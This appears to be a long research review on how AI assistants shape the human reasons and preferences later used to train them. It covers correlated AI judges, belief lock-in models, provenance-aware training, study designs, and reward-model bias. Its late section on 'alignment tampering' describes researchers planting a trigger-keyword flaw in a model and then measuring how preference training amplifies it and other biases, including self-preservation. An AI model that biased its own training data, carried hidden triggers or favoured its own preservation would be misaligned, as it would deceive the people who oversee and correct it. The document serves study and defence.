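It helps if people use different assistants. If the 1,000 people were divided equally among ten assistants with unrelated supply rates, their answers would be equivalent to about 92 independent ones. In practice, models from different companies tend to resemble each other. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured how often 21 AI judges made the same mistakes when checking labels for online shopping. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. Together, the 21 judges were equivalent to about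 2.6 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reached a similar result with nine judges from seven families.

Asking the same model again helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised that equivalent only from 1.116 to 1.123. A developer who has AI models judge people's reasons therefore shouldn't treat the models' agreement as independent confirmation either.

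In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and calculated limits on how much information dependent sources can provide.

### When people and an assistant count each other's beliefs

When people and the assistant learn from each other, each side can count its own earlier belief again. Qiu and colleagues model this with N agents, one AI and N − 1 people, who try to estimate an unknown number μ. In each round, every agent makes a new measurement of μ with some random error. An agent's *private estimate* is the average of its own measurements. The agent combines this estimate with what it hears from others to form an *aggregate belief*, and reports only that belief.

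Each belief has a confidence, which we can express as the number of measurements it seems to rest on. The AI multiplies the confidence of each person's report by λ1, and people multiply the confidence of the AI's report by λ2. A λ of 0 means ignoring the other side, and 1 means taking its stated confidence at face value. People don't talk to each other in this model. If h is a person's confidence, m is the AI's and t is the round, then

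h(t+1) = (t + 1) + λ2 m(t)

m(t+1) = (t + 1) + (N − 1)λ1 h(t)

The term t + 1 counts the agent's own measurements, and the rest comes from reports. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

h(t+2) = (t + 2) + λ2(t + 1) + (N − 1)λ1λ2 h(t)

A person's old confidence therefore returns two rounds later, multiplied by (N − 1)λ1λ2. The person treats it as new information from the AI, although part of it began as their own belief. This repeated confidence fades if the multiplier is below 1, but grows exponentially if it is above 1, while real measurements accumulate only one at a time.

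With N = 101, there are 100 people, and the multiplier is 100λ1λ2. Each side could discount the other's confidence almost tenfold and the multiplier would still exceed 1, because it does so whenever both λs are above 0.1. If both λs are 0.2, the multiplier is 4. After ten rounds, the 101 agents have made 1,010 measurements between them, but the AI is as confident as if it had over 12,000. If both λs are 0.05, the multiplier is 0.25, and after ten rounds the AI is only as confident as if it had 68 measurements.

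The growth in confidence makes early mistakes permanent. With both λs set to 0.2, the AI's report accounts for 9% of a person's aggregate belief in the second round, 59% in the third and 99% in the tenth. The influence weight k therefore rises almost to 1, so new measurements hardly matter and everyone stays close to whatever belief the first few rounds happened to produce. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values of the multiplier. At 0.9, the group's belief approached the true value. At 1.0, it still tended towards the true value, but the group became overconfident. At 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

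The main text misstates their theorem. As printed, the theorem implies that above the threshold the private estimate has no chance of converging to μ. But a private estimate averages ever more unbiased measurements, so it approaches μ whatever anyone else believes. The proof in the appendix concerns the aggregate belief instead, and with that correction the conclusion follows from the equations above. Once echoes grow exponentially, the weight of new measurements shrinks too quickly for them ever to cancel out the early errors.

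Even when the group has settled on a false value, its members' private estimates contain enough information to find the true value. When collecting reasons, a developer who could gather only these private estimates would avoid the problem. But Zindulka and colleagues found in their memory experiment that people often can't tell which ideas were originally theirs.

Qiu and colleagues caution that an assistant with millions of users is not certain to cause lock-in, even though the multiplier grows with the number of people, because people tend to trust each voice less as a group gets larger. They add that fact-checking, and abilities that AI models acquire independently of people, could pull beliefs back towards the truth. The model also assumes that neither side ever realises it is hearing its own belief again. Lock-in occurs here because each side becomes more confident every time it hears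 the other agree. An assistant that merely copied the observed share, as in the earlier retraining example, would return to the unaided share for any fixed k below 1.

### A hundred simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play both 100 people with opinions on a topic and the authority they consulted. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert, but it got its opinions from them. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. They included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether people will remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not stepping down after a cancer diagnosis.

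In each round, the agents consulted the authority and updated their opinions according to how much they had been told to trust it. Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On all four topics, opinions became less varied and converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, opinions began on both sides, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds clustered tightly around 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

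The instructions may have caused some of this. They told the agents that the authority had expertise and required them to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. Agents who can't say that an issue is complex are more likely to end up near an extreme. The same model also simulated the public and the authority, so its biases could have shifted all the agents' stances in one direction.

The agents received no new evidence about the topics, so the simulation shows that opinions can converge through an authority that only repeats them. It doesn't test whether the group would resist contrary evidence, and that resistance is an essential part of lock-in. Qiu and colleagues would like future simulations to include such evidence. Their analysis of real conversations, discussed in the previous section, doesn't settle this question either.

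### Training models to count evidence roots

One way to prevent double counting is to track where each report came from. An *evidence root* is a single original observation or argument, however many reports repeat it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained language models to base their confidence on the number of roots rather than the number of reports.

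The researchers used artificial questions with exact answers. In one example, the question is whether a valve is open, and the prior probability is 65%. Ava, who has been right in eight out of ten earlier measurements, checks the valve and reports that it is open. Cleo then repeats Ava's report without checking the valve. Under the researchers' rule for estimating reliability, Ava has a 75% chance of being right, so the probability should rise to 85% after her report and stay there after Cleo's. A model that treated Cleo's report as a second, equally reliable measurement would raise the probability to 94%.

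The researchers generated 4,000 sets of such cases for training. Within each set, the histories differed in whether a report repeated an old observation or added a new one. They trained a comparison version of each model only to give the correct probabilities for some of the histories. Their method, Latent Quotient Evidence Training (LQET), also penalised the model when a repeated report changed its answer, when a new observation had the wrong effect after repeated reports, and when the order of the reports affected its answer.

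They tested the method on Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, which have about four billion parameters each. They measured probabilities in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds.

| Measure | Qwen3-4B: comparison | Qwen3-4B: LQET | Phi-4-mini: comparison | Phi-4-mini: LQET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in updating on new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Drift after eight repeated reports | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |

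The method lowered the update error by 41% and 44%, and the drift by 91% and 89%. An upward drift of 1.01 would raise a probability from 85% to 94%, while a drift of 0.09 would raise it to 86%.

A model could also avoid drift by ignoring every new report. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues compared pairs of reports with the same author and the same result, where one report repeated an old measurement and the other described a new one. The comparison models responded to this difference only 3% and 7% as strongly as they should have, while the models trained with LQET responded 78% and 77% as strongly. LQET reduced the update error by only 11% and 14% when the prior probabilities and track records were unlike those in training. The LQET models also trained on 13 versions of each case and the comparison models on seven, so the extra examples may account for part of the improvement.

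Huang and colleagues then tested the models in a feedback loop. In each of three rounds, the model's answer entered the record as a new report, and between one and three simulated people repeated it. The more confident the model was, the more their trust in it grew and the more of them repeated it. The researchers then added a real observation. The LQET models drifted less than the other versions, responded more accurately to the new observation and ended closer to the correct answer. The errors fell by 65% to 77% for Qwen and by 79% to 91% for Phi. The simulated people followed a fixed formula, so the test doesn't show how often real people would repeat what a model tells them.

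The main obstacle to using the method on restated reasons is getting a correct history of each one, which the method does not provide. Huang and colleagues supplied the history of every report, and each report correctly cited its source and specified whether its author had made a new measurement. A restated reason seldom comes with such a history, which is hard to reconstruct afterwards. The researchers did not test missing or false histories, but they note that mistaking a repeated report for a new observation counts the evidence twice, while the opposite mistake discards evidence.

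### Whether an argument can count as evidence

Arguments differ from observations like those in the valve example. A second person's separate check of the valve is another observation, which is useful because the first person may have misread the valve. But if two people separately think of equal chances, they have thought of only one argument, and once a developer has understood it, the second person adds nothing to its content.

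The second person can still provide evidence about the argument. The person who developed it might have overlooked an objection, so it helps to know that others considered the argument and still accepted it. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* applies this idea to philosophical disputes. It uses jury theorems, which describe when a majority is more likely to be right than its individual members, to estimate how much this advantage shrinks when the members' judgments depend on one another.

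That approach, like the unknown number μ in the lock-in model, requires the question to have a correct answer. Some people would deny that the question about hospital lotteries has one. But there may still be a fact about which arguments people would endorse under the informed target, and people provide some evidence of it if they have examined an argument, but not if they have only repeated it.

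Many reasons also contain a factual claim that works like an observation, such as Ines's point that order of arrival favours people who live nearby. If 40 users each describe losing a place because they had a long journey, the developer has 40 observations that support this claim, but if 1,000 users repeat the assistant's sentence about travel, the developer has only the assistant's claim. In both cases, the conclusion that this makes order of arrival unfair is an argument and counts once.

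Suppose 1,000 people cite equal chances and one person raises the objection Tom never heard, about the patient who dies for lack of the last bed. Counting people makes the objection look negligible. Counting roots gives one argument on each side, which is a fairer starting point, but someone still has to judge which argument is stronger.

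## Collecting reasons and training on them so that the loop weakens

Before collecting data, a team can plan to limit the assistant's influence instead of only correcting for it afterwards. It can choose when to ask people for their reasons, what the assistant tells them first and how to train on their answers. None of these choices removes the loop completely, and some weaken it by discarding good reasons along with bad ones.

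### Asking before the assistant speaks

The easiest measure is to ask people what they think, and why, before they see anything an AI has written. An experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows how much this can matter. Crowdworkers sorted 200 quotes from conversations in New York into themes, including speakers' stated motives for their Covid-19 vaccine decisions. Five people read each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without AI suggestions, the workers' choices overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. The overlap rose to between 81% and 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions first, whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI.

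Readers assigned one motive, basing the decision on data, to 4 quotes without AI suggestions and to 19 with them. A team that relied on the assisted labels would have thought this motive nearly five times as common. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its average score against the crowd's labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1, although its own labels had not changed. A team should therefore keep AI suggestions away from the people who sort the reasons as well as the people who give them.

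Asking people before the conversation takes little time, but it may make them more attached to what they wrote. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Tom had no firm view about lotteries. If he had to write one down first, he might later defend it against a good argument. The team can check for this by asking only a random half of its participants beforehand and comparing what the two halves say later.

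A first answer can still contain an argument the person heard from an assistant last month. It is a warning sign when frequent users of an assistant give its most common arguments in their first answers much more often than similar people who rarely use one.

### Keeping some people and records outside the loop

To find out how far first answers have already moved, the team needs a comparison from outside the loop, such as people who have not discussed the question with an assistant, or older records.

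One objection is that unaided reasons are less informed. Ines's first view about order of arrival overlooked something she later thought important. Some unaided answers may not express a view at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often answer without having an opinion, or construct one on the spot. In tests on two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100 and, for 18.6% of prompts, flipped the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful.

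This objection is right that a developer can't learn from the pool which reasons people would endorse after thinking carefully. But the pool can show which reasons people started with, and the developer needs to know that to work out what the assistant added. If Ines's record contains both answers, the team can keep the second as her considered view without mistaking it for independent support.

The team could also make unaided answers better informed by giving everyone a page of facts, written by people without AI, about how many beds there are and how many patients die while waiting. The choice of facts can steer people too, so the team should publish the page with the data.

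Asking people the same question a month later helps identify answers they made up on the spot. However, someone who has memorised an assistant's argument may repeat it very consistently, so removing inconsistent people could increase the share of reasons repeated from an assistant. The team should check whether the arguments the assistant uses most often become more common after this filtering.

Another objection is that people who avoid AI are unusual. Suppose that 60% of the pool are over 60, compared with 30% of the public, and that 30% of older people and 15% of younger people cite equal chances. Then 24% of the pool will cite equal chances. Weighting the two age groups to match the public lowers this to 19.5%. This works for age because the team can measure it, but people may also avoid AI because they distrust large institutions, and that distrust could affect what they think of hospital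 lotteries.

The team can draw a random sample of the public and exclude only those who have discussed this question with an AI assistant. This is better than looking for people who avoid AI, because someone who uses an assistant every day to write code may never have asked it about hospital beds. The team should use new people each time, because people who take part repeatedly will think about the question more than others do. A sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points around a share of 20%.

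Older records are more reliably free of AI influence, but they gradually go out of date. Comparing the two sources helps to check both. If the pool diverges from the records mainly on arguments that the assistant often offers, the assistant's influence has probably reached the pool through friends, newspapers or other assistants.

### Offering a wider range of arguments

Some of the most useful reasons come from conversation, as Ines's did, so a team may not want to rely only on unaided answers. The team can reduce the influence of any single argument by having the assistant offer several from different sides.

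The bot in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* does this for groups. In two randomised trials, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, groups of four or five people discussed for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the discussion with a list of arguments and randomly picked one that nobody had mentioned. The bot then asked whether the group had considered it.

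In the first trial, groups with the bot used an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, the average was 15.4 without the bot, 17.4 when it appeared as a moderator and 16.6 when its name also identified it as an AI. The gains were 8% to 13%, and the AI label made no significant difference. The bot's effect was less reliable when it appeared as an ordinary participant. In that role, it did not significantly change the number of arguments each person used in the second trial.

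The researchers left out the bot's messages when they counted arguments, but they could not tell how often people repeated what it had said. The bot offered three arguments in each discussion, so repetition could account for the whole increase. A developer therefore cannot treat a wider range of arguments in the data as proof that people thought of more arguments themselves.

The list also limited what the trials could find. The researchers compiled it from a survey of 66 experts, and it contained no fringe opinions. They used the same list to count arguments, so they would have missed any unlisted argument that the bot's suggestions displaced. In the second trial, participants rated discussions with the bot as less representative in most versions, and felt that people had less opportunity to contribute.

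If an assistant offers two reasons equally often, the observed shares rank them in the same order as they would without AI, for any k below 1, as long as k is the same for both reasons. Suppose that without AI, 40% of people would cite greatest need as a reason and 20% would cite equal chances. With k = 0.5, if the assistant offers greatest need in 10% of conversations and equal chances in 70%, the observed shares are 25% and 45%, which reverses the order. If it offers both in 50% of conversations, the shares are 45% and 35%, so the order is right, though the gap is half as large as it would be without AI.

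However, presenting balanced arguments makes rare reasons look much more common than they are. If only 1% of people would cite a reason unaided, offering it in half of all conversations raises its observed share to 25.5%. A team that uses balanced arguments can learn which reasons are more common but should not report the observed shares as public opinion.

The team should also randomize which arguments each person hears, so that it can estimate k for each argument. If k is close to 1, the answers mostly reflect what the assistant said.

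### Asking for a justification before people accept a suggestion

People can hear several arguments and still accept them without thinking. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested whether having to write a justification makes people more careful. Students in a data science course each wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 gave them eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had instructed the model to write four sound suggestions and four flawed ones. One flawed suggestion cited an invented theory, and another recommended irrelevant data.

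The main comparison involved 129 students. All of them accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, but a randomly chosen half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 31% | 16% |

The fall in the acceptance of flawed suggestions was statistically significant. The small rise for sound ones was not, and the difference in accepting everything narrowly missed significance. A third group could accept all the suggestions at once, and 32% did, about the same share as among students who only had to decide on each one separately, so extra clicks alone seem to achieve little. The screen also showed a note saying that AI can make mistakes, but students without the writing requirement still often accepted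 flawed suggestions, which fits the failure of warnings in some of the earlier experiments.

As a result, acceptance became better evidence that a suggestion was sound. Without a written reason, a student's acceptance multiplies the odds that a suggestion is sound by 81/65, or about 1.25. With one, it multiplies them by 86/41, or about 2.1. But students who wrote reasons still accepted 64% of all suggestions, compared with 73% for the others. Writing reasons mainly changes which of the AI's points people adopt, and those points still come from the AI.

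Justifications can bring AI-supplied reasons into the data. Tao and colleagues found that some students defended a badly chosen structure by repeating the benefits the AI had promised, such as better flow. A team should therefore use justifications to screen what people accept, not as new human reasons. Other signs of failure are easier to spot, such as students writing the same few words for every flawed suggestion or giving vague approval.

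Students who did not accept everything spent about five minutes on their decisions when they had to write reasons and two minutes when they didn't, so the study can't separate the effect of writing from the effect of the extra time. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, so the acceptance rates don't show what happens in ordinary use. Students who didn't know the subject well enough missed some of the flaws. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned a factual problem with it.

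Users' ratings are a poor guide to whether such measures are worthwhile. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users sometimes give favourable ratings to conversations that could weaken their control over their own judgments. A preference model used to train assistants also sometimes favoured such responses, though the tendency was not strong. People may prefer an assistant that settles the question for them over one that makes them write a reason.

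### Weighting and mixing the training data

Once the team has the answers, it can give less weight to a reason if the assistant supplied it earlier in the same conversation. The log should show who mentioned the reason first, because an assistant may just be repeating the user's own point.

The right weight is hard to choose. In the hospital example with 1,000 users and k = 0.5, the assistant offers equal chances to 700 people, of whom 420 cite it. Of the other 300, 30 cite it. Counting every answer fully puts the share who cite equal chances at 45%. Removing the 420 answers leaves 580 people, of whom 30, or 5%, cite it. That is much too low, because many of the removed people would have cited equal chances anyway. The team would have to give each of the 420 answers a weight of about a quarter to recover the true unaided share of 20%. With k = 0.2, the weight would have to be almost a half.

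The team therefore needs an estimate of k to choose the weight, and with that estimate it can calculate the unaided share directly. Down-weighting is more useful for choosing individual training examples than for estimating totals. It also misses arguments from earlier conversations and from other companies' assistants. If the weighted share is still far above the share in the outside pool, influence from elsewhere is a likely cause.

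The alternative is to mix in reference data, such as answers from the outside pool. In the theoretical work on retraining, enough reference data made the loop settle at a single end point, though not always the right one. The balance of the reference data also matters. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found in controlled experiments that training after the initial stage amplifies imbalances of opinion in the training text. A reference set that slightly favours one reason could therefore produce a model that strongly favours it.

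The same experiments showed that further training does not always remove an existing preference. Whether it did depended on the training method and the mix of opinions in the data. Preferences also passed from one model to another when the second learned from the first's output. A team that has an AI write or expand its reference data could therefore bring back the bias it is trying to remove.

### Penalising shifts away from a baseline

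A team can also change what it trains the assistant to achieve. The best-known early proposal was for recommender systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues suggested penalizing a recommender for shifting users' preferences away from a baseline its designers consider safe.

They used two baselines. One was a user's initial preferences, u₀. The other, u_nat, was what the user would have come to prefer with random recommendations. If x is the item that the user chooses and r(x, u) is its value to someone with preferences u, the recommender maximises the total over time of

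r(x, u_now) + ν₁ r(x, u₀) + ν₂ r(x, u_nat)

where u_now is what the user currently prefers, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two added terms. A recommender that turns someone into a fan of conspiracy theories scores well on the first term but badly on the other two, because the person would not otherwise have valued such videos.

In a simulation, users became more predictable when their preferences moved in certain directions, so a recommender that planned ahead had an incentive to shift preferences that way. Without the penalty, it scored 7.49 for engagement, but −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. With the penalty, engagement fell about 30%, to 5.28, and the other two scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57. Training the recommender against a user model learned from past data gave similar results.

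The users were simulated, and the researchers had chosen a setting that rewarded manipulation. They also acknowledged that their list of safe changes was incomplete, so the penalty would discourage some harmless changes.

By 2024, Carroll and colleagues were more sceptical of such baselines, which can still cause unwanted influence or preserve views that people would be better off losing. In one example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, although he might have come to question them. In 2026, Kanwal and Tran proposed treating alignment as the control of how preferences develop, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and are not manipulated into them. This allows for good changes, but someone has to decide which ones are good.

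Training could penalise the assistant whenever the observed share, r, differs from the unaided share, b. Since r = (1 − k)b + ka, the difference r − b equals k(a − b), so the assistant could avoid the penalty only by offering each argument exactly as often as people already give it. It would never offer an argument that nobody had thought of, so it could not have helped Ines. The team could look for this problem by checking whether people still meet arguments that were missing from their first answers.

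### How a model can bias its own preference data

All these measures concern influence on people. A model can also bias its training data without changing anyone's mind, because it writes the answers that annotators compare. Hahm and colleagues call this *alignment tampering*. It can happen when a model's better answers also contain a bias. Annotators choose those answers for their quality, but the comparison doesn't record that reason. The reward model then learns to favour both the quality and the bias, and training makes both more common.

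To test this, the researchers deliberately trained the flaw into Qwen2.5-7B. When a prompt contained "can you", a little under half of the model's answers were helpful and safe but kept using the word "AI". The rest were unhelpful or harmful and did not use it. The researchers then used GPT-4.1 in place of human annotators to rank four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a pair in the preference data.

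In 41% of the pairs, the preferred answer contained the keyword and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse occurred in 0.12%. For twenty human annotators who judged answers to 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. The keyword itself didn't make the answers attractive, since GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without it 79% of the time when two answers had similar content.

The reward model nevertheless learned to score answers containing the keyword higher, and did so in 77% of new pairs with similar content. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, had the same effect. A milder method, generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, raised the share from 20% to 60%.

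The same milder method amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a model's wish to preserve itself. Further tests identified what the effect depends on:

- When biased answers were only slightly better than the others, the share of biased answers rose from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds were of similar quality, it did not rise.
- The trigger phrase was unnecessary. Without it, the share of biased answers went from 45% to 97%.
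- Reward models from other developers, which did not favour the keyword, still selected more biased answers because those answers were better.
- The biased data could affect models without the flaw. After reinforcement learning with reward models trained on those data, the keyword's share rose from 10% to 21% in one such model and from 11% to 15% in another.
- When only 5% of the preference pairs linked the keyword to quality, selection by reward amplified the bias about as much as with the original data.

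The researchers then tried several defences, including three reward models designed to resist misleading patterns in the data. The table gives the highest share of biased answers under reinforcement learning and the win rate, which is how often judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Defence | Method | Biased answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | Averages several reward models | 100% | Above 90% |
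| RRM | Adds altered examples to separate quality from irrelevant features | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | Limits the information that the reward model can use | 59% | 64% |

RRM and InfoRM reduced the bias but also removed much of the improvement in quality. Repeating the whole process with fresh comparisons had a similar drawback. The bias still grew quickly in the first three rounds and was much weaker by the fifth, but by then answers were also improving more slowly.

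Hahm and colleagues also proposed a way to detect tampering by checking whether a model's answers to one prompt fall into two clusters, one with higher rewards than the other. This flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and two for an ordinary one. However, the method had a false positive rate of 56% in identifying which prompts contained the trigger, so it is not yet a practical detector. It is also unknown whether ordinary training produces such a strong link between quality and bias.

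### When asking raters for their reasons fails

Alignment tampering depends on comparisons that don't record why an annotator preferred an answer, so asking for reasons seems an obvious remedy. It might well work for the keyword. Few annotators would write that they liked an answer because it kept mentioning AI, so favouring the word wouldn't help a reward model that had to match their reasons.

Checking reasons can also expose a reward model that is right by accident. *R-Align* (2026) calls this *spurious correctness*. In its example, a model picks the better of two answers but gives the bullet points as its reason, when the answer was better because it showed empathy.

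The remedy fails when the bias takes the form of an argument. Suppose an assistant writes clear answers in favour of a lottery, always citing equal chances, and clumsy ones in favour of order of arrival. A rater prefers the clear answer and, when asked why, cites its point that everyone gets the same chance. The rater may have been responding to the clear prose, or may have heard the argument from the same assistant a month ago. In either case, the verdict and the reason both support the assistant's bias, so a reward for matching human reasons would make the bias stronger.

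Wu's choice blindness experiment suggests how often annotators take their reasons from the text in front of them. When their choice was secretly switched, 21% of the justifications they wrote drew on the response they had rejected, 35% drew on the one they had chosen, and 36% were too vague to trace.

Ordinary accuracy checks may not reveal the damage. Wu trained reward models on data with some preferences reversed at random. Reversing 10% of the preferences lowered a small reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. Statistical tests could detect the change, but they required several trained models or a clean reference.

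A team can ask raters what a good answer should contain before showing them any. Wu similarly recommends that annotators state their criteria before choosing. Asking first keeps raters from borrowing reasons from the responses on the screen, but not from earlier conversations.

The team can also separate arguments from writing quality by having each argument appear equally often in the better-written answer. Raters who reward clear prose will then no longer favour equal chances by accident. In the tampering experiments, the bias stopped growing when biased and unbiased answers were equally good.

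### A protocol for the lottery question

Suppose a team wants to train an assistant on people's reasons for and against allocating scarce hospital beds by lottery. It recruits a cross-section of 4,000 members of the public and combines three measures: asking first, varying the arguments and mixing in reference data. The results below are invented.

1. Everyone gives a view and reasons on a plain form before talking to the assistant. Equal chances appears in 20% of these first answers.
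2. Everyone discusses the question with the assistant, which presents a case for and a case against a lottery. It includes equal chances for a random half of the participants. Separately, it tells a random half that a lottery saves the most lives. This is wrong, because a draw ignores who will die without a bed. The team warns everyone at the start that some arguments contain mistakes, and corrects this one at the end of the study.
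3. Some weeks later, everyone gives a view and reasons again. The people who sort the answers see no AI suggestions and don't know who heard which argument.
4. The team removes answers that repeat the false claim, and trains the next assistant on equal numbers of first and later answers.

In the later answers, 44% of those who heard the equal-chances argument cite it, compared with 14% of the others, a gain of 30 points, so k is 0.3. The false claim appears in 12% of answers from those who heard it and 2% of the rest, a gain of 10 points. The difference between the two gains is 20 points, with a margin of error of about three. If these arguments are typical, the odds that an argument is sound triple when a person takes it up after hearing it.

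The first answers serve as reference data. Because the assistant offered "equal chances" as a reason to half the participants, that reason appears in 29% of the later answers and about 24.5% of the mixture. If the next assistant offers it at that rate and nothing else changes, it will appear in about 20.7% of the next round's mixture. The team should recruit new people for each round so that a lasting change of mind like Ines's can spread into the first answers too, and the reference data won't hold the assistant to outdated views.

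The test is too easy to pass. Participants know that some arguments contain mistakes, so they may check more carefully than ordinary users. A false claim is also easier to notice than an omission like the one that misled Tom. The team should use several flawed arguments, including a one-sided case made entirely of true statements.

Before it looks at the results, the team should commit to stop using the later answers if flawed arguments gain as much as sound ones, within the margin of error. If the false claim also gained 30 points, people would be repeating whatever the assistant told them, and a larger sample would only measure the repetition more precisely. A high k alone would not justify stopping, because people who check carefully may still adopt most of the good arguments they hear. If the later answers failed the test, the team could still use the first answers, which it collected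 before the assistant said anything.
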